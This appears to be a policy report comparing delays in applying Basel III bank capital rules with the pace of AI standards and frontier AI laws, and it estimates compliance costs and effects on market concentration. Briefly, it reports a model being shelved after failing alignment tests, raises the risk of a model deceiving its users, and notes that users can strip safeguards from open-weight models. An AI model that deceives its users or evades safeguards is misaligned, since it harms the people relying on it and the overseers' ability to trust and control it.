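The Basel Committee wanted its members to apply the final part of Basel III from January 2022, but moved the date to January 2023 when the pandemic began. The three largest Western jurisdictions all missed the new deadline.

| | Most of the rules | Market risk |
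|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | January 2027, with capital increases offset until the end of 2029 |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models |
| United States | No start date | No start date |

US regulators proposed their version in July 2023. After the banks campaigned against it, the regulators proposed a new one on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's board has scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

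The second proposal would place the cost on fewer banks. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a comparison of the two proposals by the law firm Simpson Thacher, shows that the first applied every part of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, while the second generally raises that threshold to $700 billion. A bank with $300 billion would not have to do most of the new calculations unless it trades heavily or chooses to adopt them. The largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets once instead of twice. The regulators also removed the 20 percentage points they had added to Basel's risk weights for mortgages, and dropped the output floor, which was part of the Committee's 2017 agreement. Nine years after that agreement, the United States may apply rules that fall short of the international standard in places.

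In Britain, the PRA has kept closer to the agreed text but has repeatedly postponed applying it. The law firm Slaughter and May counted the January 2025 announcement as the third delay. The Bank of England's reasons included competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about the American timetable. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) reports that the final British rules keep the January 2027 start but give an extra year to banks that model their own market risk.

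In the EU, the European Commission postponed the market-risk rules twice, by a year each time. The second postponement, in the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025), moved them to January 2027, and the Commission then had no legal power left to delay them again. In June 2026 it therefore kept that start date but introduced a multiplier that cancels any increase in required capital until the end of 2029, according to AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks in Europe's financial markets. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) less exactly describes this as a three-year delay. The European Parliament and the member governments had up to six months to object.

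Even that may not be the last change. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would start work later in the year on new market-risk rules to keep EU banks level with American ones. In December, the Commission was still deciding what the rules should contain (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

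Britain has therefore been waiting for the United States, and the EU has been waiting for both. Each government has a reason to let others go first. Suppose a rule would cost one bank in each of two countries €50 million a year. If both countries apply it on the same day, neither bank loses business to the other. If one country goes first, its bank pays €50 million a year that its competitor does not, and may lose customers. Both governments could want the rule and still wait for each other indefinitely. The Basel Committee's members have agreed on a text, but the Committee cannot make them apply it by a given date.

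### What makes agreement slow or quick

Voting rules cannot be the main cause of slow standards, although the need for consensus is the usual explanation. The first part of Basel III took one year, even though one determined member can hold up a Basel text, while ISO projects commonly take three years and require less agreement. According to ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote, the draft needs 20 participating members in favour and no more than 10 votes against from all 40.

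ISO allows 20 weeks to translate a draft and vote on it, and about 20 more for the final vote and publication, which together make up roughly a quarter of a three-year project. Experts spend most of the remaining time writing the text and settling their disagreements over it.

International standards seem to take longer to agree when negotiators have more to write. Basel I set a minimum capital ratio with a few simple risk weights, and the first part of Basel III mainly raised the minimum and tightened the definition of capital. Basel II and the final part of Basel III changed how banks measure risk, and each took at least five years because negotiators had to work out formulas for many kinds of loan, ask banks to test them, and revise them. The Basel Committee also agreed the first part of Basel III quickly in 2010 partly because it left some work for later, rewriting its new liquidity requirements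 in 2013 and 2014.

A crisis speeds up agreement on how strict a rule should be. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Committee had a full draft within 15 months and a final text within 27, and heads of government endorsed the new standards in between. The urgency then faded. In the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), the opening speaker acknowledged that the post-crisis reforms had made banks much more resilient, but noted that almost two decades had passed and argued that parts of the reforms might need adjusting.

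Basel I also shows how a few countries with a large market can speed up agreement. In January 1987, while the Committee's talks were moving slowly, American and British regulators published a joint proposal. Japanese and continental European banks needed access to New York and London, and their governments risked having to accept rules they had not helped to write. The Committee published its own draft eleven months later. At the time, it represented about a dozen countries, compared with 28 jurisdictions today.

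The two quick agreements were simpler than the two slow ones, and each also followed a shock or an ultimatum, so four rounds of negotiation are too few to separate these causes. For the slow ones, applying the text has taken longer than agreeing on it. Basel II took ten years to go from final text to use by American banks, twice as long as it took to negotiate. By then the first part of Basel III was more than three years old.

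Domestic politics accounts for some of the time this second stage takes. The Reuters journalists White and Tabahriti link Britain's delay of the rules for banks' market-risk models to the Labour government's calls for regulators to be less risk-averse and to support growth in finance. A government that agreed to a standard in Basel may lose office or change its mind before its regulators put the standard into law.

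### What delay costs, and whom

Delay saves money for a bank that faces a large increase in required capital. Suppose regulators postpone the rules for a year. A bank that keeps its project team of 40 people, at £100,000 each a year, spends an extra £4 million. But if the rules would have required £200 million more capital, and capital costs 6 percentage points more than the debt it replaces, the bank also saves £12 million. A bank whose capital requirement would not have changed loses the £4 million. Banks facing the largest capital increases therefore have the most reason to lobby for a postponement, which hurts banks that prepare early the most.

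Banks in the EU must build and run the new market-risk calculations from January 2027, so they pay the full administrative cost, but a multiplier lets them avoid most of the substantive cost for three years.

The delay has also cost small British mortgage lenders potential savings. The final reforms lower the standardised risk weight for the safest mortgages, which frees £1,200 of capital on a £100,000 loan and saves £72 a year if capital costs 6 percentage points more than debt. The PRA originally planned to start in January 2025, so a small lender with £1 billion of such mortgages misses about £1.4 million in savings over the two-year delay. Meanwhile, large competitors that use their own risk models keep their advantage for longer.

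Postponing the start of a phase-in without moving its end also makes the change more abrupt. MNI's *BOE* (2025) reports that the PRA kept January 2030 as the date for full application. Large British banks will have three years to adjust to the output floor instead of five.

When countries apply a standard at different times, a bank with trading desks in London, Frankfurt and New York may have to maintain an old model for one regulator and a new one for another. The PRA cited "the costs and complexity of running different models across jurisdictions" when it proposed to delay its market-risk models, according to IFR, a finance magazine. This cost falls mainly on the largest banks, so delay does not always help them.

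Uncertainty raises banks' costs even if the rules never change. The American proposal of March 2026 gave no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes noted that risk teams struggle to get money for a project without one. Their banks may then have to hire in a hurry, at the same time as every other bank. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, similarly told Congress that finishing the rules would give banks more certainty in planning their capital.

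### The late standards for the EU's AI Act

In May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

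The Commission wanted the work finished by the end of April 2025, which allowed 23 months. That is about a third less than an ISO project may take, and engineers had little settled practice in these subjects to write down. The two bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to publish the most delayed standards after one successful vote, skipping the usual second vote. They aimed to have the main texts ready by the last quarter of 2026.

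In 2026 lawmakers also delayed parts of the EU's AI Act, partly because the standards were not ready. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased, though the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026.

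Without the delay, companies would have had to defend their own reading of the law to a regulator. That is harder for a small software supplier than for a large bank, so the delay may have helped small suppliers more. It helped less if a supplier had already paid for advice based on draft standards, which could still change.

Under the same law, a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models took less time to write. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late. Hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts, but the experts did not need their consent. The code is regional and covers fewer subjects than the standards, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a text need not be slow to write just because it is about AI.

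### Faster agreements in 2026

Governments and companies reached two AI agreements in the autumn of 2026 much faster than any Basel text was agreed. Companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government, on 29 September. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

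Three months from signature to an auditor's appointment is very quick. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without common standards to apply. Four months is also a short time to write the standards, unless they are brief or borrow from existing texts. The accord had few parties and one government with a large market, two of the conditions that helped Basel I, but it is a national agreement. It avoids the slowest stages of an international standard because other governments do not have to agree to it and no legislature has to pass it.

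The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is international but looser. It includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Six countries and ten companies signed it. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could sign without knowing of anything it would have to change.

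Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The first part of Basel III met a similar timetable, but the Basel Committee's members were supervisors who had worked together for decades, were amending an existing text, and had just watched banks fail. A UN framework would involve far more governments, and they would have no existing rulebook to amend. A year might be enough for a statement of principles, but probably not for testing requirements that an auditor could apply.

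### Does AI change too fast for this method?

These dates give some support to the view that AI changes faster than international standards can. If work on a standard had begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and moved at the pace of Basel II, the text would be agreed in late 2027 and bind large firms in all three economies around 2037. An ISO project started at the same time could have published its standard by late 2025. But AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* notes that bodies usually review a standard at least every five years, so a test designed for the chatbots of 2025 could stay in force until 2030.

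The Basel Committee designed Basel II partly to catch up with the financial innovation of the 1990s. The rules first applied in 2007, the year the financial crisis began, and the Committee soon started rewriting them. It had approved the use of banks' own credit-risk models in 2004 and did not restrict them until 2017. If a standard for frontier AI contained a comparable mistake, such as a safety test that unsafe models could easily pass, thirteen years would be too long to wait for a correction.

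Other parts of the Basel rules have lasted well, including the 8 percent minimum set in 1988, although the Committee has replaced most of the original methods for calculating what that minimum applies to. Some AI rules may last too, because a duty to test a model before release, report serious incidents or hire an independent auditor does not depend on how the model works, unlike a list of approved tests or a training compute threshold. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that puts technical details in a text that every member must renegotiate.

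Lawmakers can fix the duties in the main text and let a smaller body update the details. The AI Act already allows the Commission to change the Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. But the power to act quickly can also be used to weaken a rule. The Commission used a delegated act for its market-risk multiplier because other countries had not kept to the timetable, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*.

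Governments that host leading AI developers would have the same reason to wait for each other as those that host large banks, and perhaps a stronger one if they think a few months' lead matters. Faster drafting would not remove that reason. In 1987 the United States and Britain overcame the problem because foreign banks needed access to their markets. The United States and China have the most comparable position in frontier AI, and neither signed the Paris Call.

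## What frontier AI rules require and what compliance is estimated to cost

No international standard for frontier AI binds developers yet, but regional and state laws do. These laws mainly require developers to assess how dangerous their models could be, publish how they manage the risks, and report serious incidents. Published estimates suggest this work adds little to the cost of building a frontier model. But the estimates are rough and leave out what could be the largest costs, such as those of a delayed release.

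### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the US think tank CSIS, gives the thresholds. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP of compute must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The EU presumes that a model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the upper tier.

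The Act describes these duties only broadly, and the voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Developers who sign the code agree, for example, to have outsiders evaluate a model unless it resembles one already judged safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. But Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

California's SB 53 has a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Its duties also depend on revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Every developer above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also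 publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review the framework every year, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and model reports that New York and California require as identical. New York also makes large developers file a statement about their owners every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

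| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties from | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Fuller duties from | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Also $500 million in revenue | Also $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
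| Outside evaluation | Under the code, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

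Both American laws began as stricter bills. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York's governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

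An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the only one in the United States that requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The audits are annual and apply to large frontier developers (KPMG, 2026).

Few companies fall under any of these laws. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's upper tier covered about six times as many known models as the American laws. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. However, it also says that no model has yet passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch's count.

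A compute threshold can also miss capable models. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the EU's guidelines do not count the compute that went into the larger model.

### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed cost estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, published it in December 2023, near the end of the negotiations on the Act. It covers a draft by the European Parliament that the EU did not adopt, and it adds up three costs for each model:

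- **Internal tests.** Five employees work for three months on a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Two are researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest advertised salary The Future Society found, and three are legal or operations staff on €200,000. The tests take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.
- **An outside evaluation.** The evaluator works ten days a month at $3,000 a day, with help from the developer's staff. At 10²⁴ FLOP this takes one month, and one model in ten needs a second evaluation. At 10²⁶ FLOP it takes three months, and nine in ten need a second.
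- **Documentation and quality management.** These cost €360,000 whatever the model's size.

Total compliance costs are about €0.82 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and €1.41 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The larger model costs 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance, but the investment needed to build it is about 33 times as large, at €1.99 billion compared with €61 million. The Future Society therefore puts compliance at 1.34 percent of investment for the smaller model and 0.07 percent for the larger one.

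These percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society includes the full purchase price of the chips, reasoning that developers must pay for them before they can train anything. But a developer can use the same chips for later models and to serve customers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10²⁶ FLOP at about $100 million. The last two columns of the table use that figure, scaled down in proportion to compute for smaller models. The Future Society assumes a staff cost of €41 million a year for models of every size.

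| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of investment, with chips bought outright | Share of one training run plus a year's staff | Share of one training run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.4% | 1.9% | 89% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.4% | 1.9% | 11% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

As a share of the combined cost of one training run and a year's staff, compliance is about 1 percent for the largest model, rather than 0.07 percent. The smaller developer's share is then less than twice the larger one's, rather than 19 times. But this assumes that a company training at 10²⁴ FLOP employs as many people as one training at 10²⁶. If the smaller company had a tenth of the staff, compliance would be about 16 percent of its costs. The burden falls more heavily on smaller developers, but The Future Society's figures are not enough to determine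 by how much.

The law as adopted spares these developers most of the cost. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls into the EU's lower tier, so its developer does not have to pay for the evaluations. The source cited by The Future Society estimates documentation costs at €20,000 to €30,000, and a copyright policy would cost extra. Documentation would therefore make up at most 0.6 percent of costs for the company with a tenth of the staff.

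Compliance remains a small share of the largest developers' training costs at current prices. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that a frontier training programme now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Future Society's figure of €1.41 million, or about $1.5 million, would be 0.3 percent of a $500 million programme. AI researchers' pay has risen since 2023, but even a tripled compliance bill would be 0.9 percent of that programme. It would be 0.5 percent or less of the cost of the $1 billion to $3 billion models that forecasters expect in late 2027.

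Compliance would have to cost $25 million to reach 5 percent of a $500 million programme. That is enough to employ 50 people for a year at $500,000 each, whereas The Future Society estimates that internal testing of a 10²⁶ FLOP model takes about two person-years. A company that tests much more thoroughly or releases several models a year could spend far more than the estimate, though it would not need a new quality management system for each model.

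### Estimates in hours

Rinehart (2025) estimated that complying with the original RAISE bill would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The estimate appears in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. At $200 an hour, the high first-year estimate would cost $562,000, or about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

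These hours came from language models, not from companies. Rinehart asked several leading models to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. He had tried a similar method on a proposed US Commerce Department rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the government every quarter. For that rule, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) gives first-year estimates per company of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. This fourfold spread suggests that the RAISE figures are little more than guesses. The RAISE figures also cover requirements that New York later dropped, including regular outside audits.

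The Commerce Department's figure is one of the few official estimates for frontier developers, and it is not much more reliable. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but with five companies the average would be 1,000. Business groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. They had an incentive to say so, but official paperwork estimates can be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by a US government watchdog that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

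Some much higher estimates are for different rules. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats one estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both are for AI systems in general rather than frontier models. Seventeen percent of a $500 million training programme would be $85 million, more than 50 times The Future Society's figure.

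### What the estimates leave out

The estimates cover mainly administrative costs and omit some of them. Rinehart estimated the hours a company's own staff would work, but did not include an auditor's fee. The Future Society budgeted for an outsider to test each model, but not for a yearly audit of the company's safety practices like the one Illinois requires. If ten auditors each worked for 60 days at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, the audit would cost $1.8 million, more than the organization's total estimate for a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

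The Future Society's estimate also leaves out security, which the draft it studied required. Developers have to protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Guarding them against a foreign intelligence service may require new hardware, secure buildings and staff vetting. Developers would pay for much of this anyway, because a thief who copied the weights would have the product. The compliance cost is therefore only the cost of the additional security that a law makes them buy.

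The cost of legal liability varies greatly between the EU and US states. A 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine in California costs a developer $50,000 on average. A company with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine costs the company $6 million on average, about four times The Future Society's estimate for the largest models.

Delay could cost more than all of these. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the shelved model would have brought in an extra $30 million a week, a six-week delay would have cost $180 million in revenue, more than 100 times The Future Society's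 estimate. The actual loss may have been much smaller, since customers could keep using older models. Releasing a model that deceived its users could also have been expensive.

OpenAI's decision followed its own standards, so this delay is not a cost of regulation. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that has promised to withhold any model that fails a certain test could therefore break the law by releasing one. A delay the company chose for itself is then legally required, and its cost depends on what the company promised, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

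Some companies may keep a model out of a market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Slaughter and May expect that some providers could delay or withhold features there. Other companies may change their models worldwide, because running a separate version for each region takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic, for example, adopted a text watermark globally and linked it to the AI Act. In such cases, users outside the EU also bear part of the burden of an EU rule.

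### How much work the laws duplicate

A developer that operates in the EU, California and New York can reuse some of its compliance work across all three. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. One document can meet much of these shared requirements, and a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the model report in both California and New York.

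New York therefore adds little work for a company that already complies in California. Suppose the quarterly summary of internal risks takes 100 hours to prepare, and sending a version to a second state takes another 10. The company spends 440 hours a year on both states instead of the 800 it would need to prepare each state's summaries from scratch. It also has to file the ownership statement and pay New York's fee.

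The EU adds more work, most of which does not repeat what the American laws require. Its code of practice covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the American laws do not. A developer may have to design tests for these risks that no American regulator requires.

Incident reporting is harder to combine because the definitions differ. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt. The EU's code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground. Lawyers may have to analyse each incident under every law, even when the reports share most of their facts. Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own,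 but neither provision covers a report made to the other state or to the EU.

So far these laws mostly repeat each other rather than contradict each other, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that repetition is a smaller problem for US firms than contradiction. Conflicting state rules on how to develop a model could force a company to train two versions, at a cost of about a billion dollars, according to Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog. Current American laws regulate what developers disclose and how they manage risk, and do not set conflicting rules for training.

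Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If they do, each new law adds compliance costs only where it goes beyond that standard. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years. Under the bill, large developers would have somewhat less filing and legal work, but all of them would need an independent assessment, which only Illinois now requires.

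### Whether AI could do the compliance work

AI tools may lower some of these costs. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, also writes about compliance costs vanishing.

Early compliance tools mainly address the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems rather than frontier models. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made up of two AI agents and evaluates it on nine AI systems. One agent looks for gaps in compliance, such as missing logs or too little human oversight. The other ranks possible remedies by relevance and effort. The tool is meant to reduce experts' work without replacing them.

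Using AI for compliance work could save smaller developers proportionately more. Documentation and quality management make up 44 percent of The Future Society's cost estimate for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, but 25 percent at 10²⁶. If AI did all of this work for free, the total would fall from €0.82 million to €0.46 million for the smaller model and from €1.41 million to €1.05 million for the larger one. Small firms often lack the legal expertise to interpret the AI Act, so a reliable tool could also save them from hiring a lawyer for routine questions.

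*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes writing "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. This would ease the concern that regulation favours large firms. But the dangers a rule is meant to prevent may emerge before the tools are available, and someone would have to decide when the tools were good enough.

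Automation cannot remove every compliance cost. Lawfare notes that firms still lose money when a rule makes them move resources away from their most productive use. A tool that writes a safety report in minutes does not recover sales lost while a model's release is delayed. Auditors may also be reluctant to rely on a developer's own model to judge whether that model is safe. The largest developers may benefit from automation first, because they can use their most capable models before anyone else can buy access to them.

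## Whether frontier AI rules would concentrate the market

On most estimates, complying with today's frontier AI laws adds less than 1 percent to the cost of a leading developer's training programme. Some critics nevertheless expect these laws to protect the largest AI companies, much as Basel II helped the largest banks. Their argument has four premises:

1. A large part of the cost of compliance is fixed.
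2. That cost is large compared with what a company must spend anyway to enter the market.
3. Smaller rivals have to pay it.
4. Nothing offsets their disadvantage.

The premise about fixed costs is true of frontier AI. The other premises are false for most companies under current laws, but stricter laws could make them true.

### Why the market is already concentrated

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a lot but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. Suppose training costs $500 million and each user costs $50 a year to serve. To break even in a year, a company with 10 million users must charge each of them $100, while a company with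 100 million users can charge $55. The same model can also serve many industries with small changes, and the engineers, data and chips needed to build a rival are scarce.

The cost of competing has risen steeply since 2023, when Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

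The same accounts give some reason to doubt that extra users are cheap to serve. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, while its computing costs rose from about $3.3 billion to $5.6 billion. That is about 33 cents of extra computing costs for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of the increase was probably for training, but if much of it went on serving customers, economies of scale are weaker than Vipra and Korinek assumed.

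Leadership has also changed hands. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure a year earlier, and PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts its coding tool's share of business use of AI for coding at 54 percent. That share alone adds 2,916 points to the HHI for business AI coding, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. But Anthropic was already one of the leading developers in 2023, so its rise is better evidence of competition among established companies than of easy entry. When Epoch AI searched for the largest models, it started with seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. xAI was founded only in 2023, so a newcomer can still join this group if it can raise billions of dollars.

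### Fixed costs and the cost of entry

Testing and documenting a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The Future Society estimates that this cost rises by a factor of only 1.7 when training compute rises a hundredfold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the GDPR, arguing that uniform duties weigh more heavily on small firms, and treats the resulting benefit to large firms as the most robust finding. The evidence that this benefit lasts is weaker, because most of the rise in concentration among website vendors after the GDPR disappeared within about six months.

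For frontier developers, however, compliance is a tiny fixed cost compared with the others. Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 ran at about $18 billion a year. A compliance bill of $100 million a year, far above any estimate for the present laws, would add 0.6 percent to that. In the Cournot model, the highest fixed cost at which a market has exactly four firms is 44 percent above the lowest, so a rise of 0.6 percent would reduce the number of firms only if one was already about to leave.

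The premise fits small banks much better. A bank with $80 million in assets might spend a sixth of its annual profit on fixed compliance costs, and opening such a bank takes millions of dollars rather than billions.

### Whether smaller rivals have to pay

Most smaller developers fall below the thresholds in the American laws. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers this one of the main advantages of regulating by training compute. Companies that can afford a frontier training run can also afford the scrutiny, and Belfield expects compliance to be "a small fraction of the overall cost of development".

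Ball objects that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If each developer had five such models, the EU's upper tier would cover roughly 20 to 60 companies. A training run of that size costs about $10 million, so a compliance bill of around €1 million would be a real burden for some of these companies.

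More efficient training has the opposite effect. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by around 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 2 × 10²⁵ next year, and a company a year behind the leaders could stay well below the American threshold. A fixed compute threshold therefore applies to small companies that keep increasing their compute, but not to those that match last year's models with less compute. The second group may be larger, and a dangerous capability could spread among those companies without any of the fuller duties applying.

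Ball would prefer to regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now update their models almost every week. The $500 million revenue condition in California and New York is a step in that direction. It exempts small developers from the fuller duties regardless of how much compute they use for training, but it gives a company just below the threshold a reason to limit its growth.

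### What might offset the disadvantage

Established developers already do much of the compliance work. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it stated that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law therefore costs these companies little extra, while a newcomer that crosses the thresholds has to set up all the required practices from scratch. Ball suggests that developers could save money by sharing safety research and test methods. They risk antitrust investigations if they share these directly, so the industry's Frontier Model Forum has begun to act as an intermediary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum, and smaller rivals will benefit from the savings only if they can join or the Forum publishes the results.

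Frontier AI rules could also help newcomers, who can copy what works from their competitors' published frameworks. Newcomers can also use compliance to reassure business customers who do not know them, as an unknown producer can use a certificate. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

### Effects on three groups of companies

Current laws are unlikely to reduce the number of frontier AI companies. Government decisions about a single product may matter more to these companies than compliance costs. In 2026 the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Fable model after Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, took concerns about the model to the White House, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's alarm may have been sincere, but it also sells rival models, and some analysts suspected a commercial motive. Competitors have a reason to report each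 other when a rule gives officials wide discretion over releases.

Companies just behind the frontier compete much harder than those at it. Vipra and Korinek expected this because such models need fewer scarce engineers and less of the newest hardware. The main risk to these companies is what a rule requires, especially if they publish their models' weights. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse and block it. Ball notes that once anyone can download the weights, monitoring is often infeasible and users can strip out the safeguards. Developers that publish weights therefore could not meet a duty to monitor every user, and would have to stop publishing them or leave the market.

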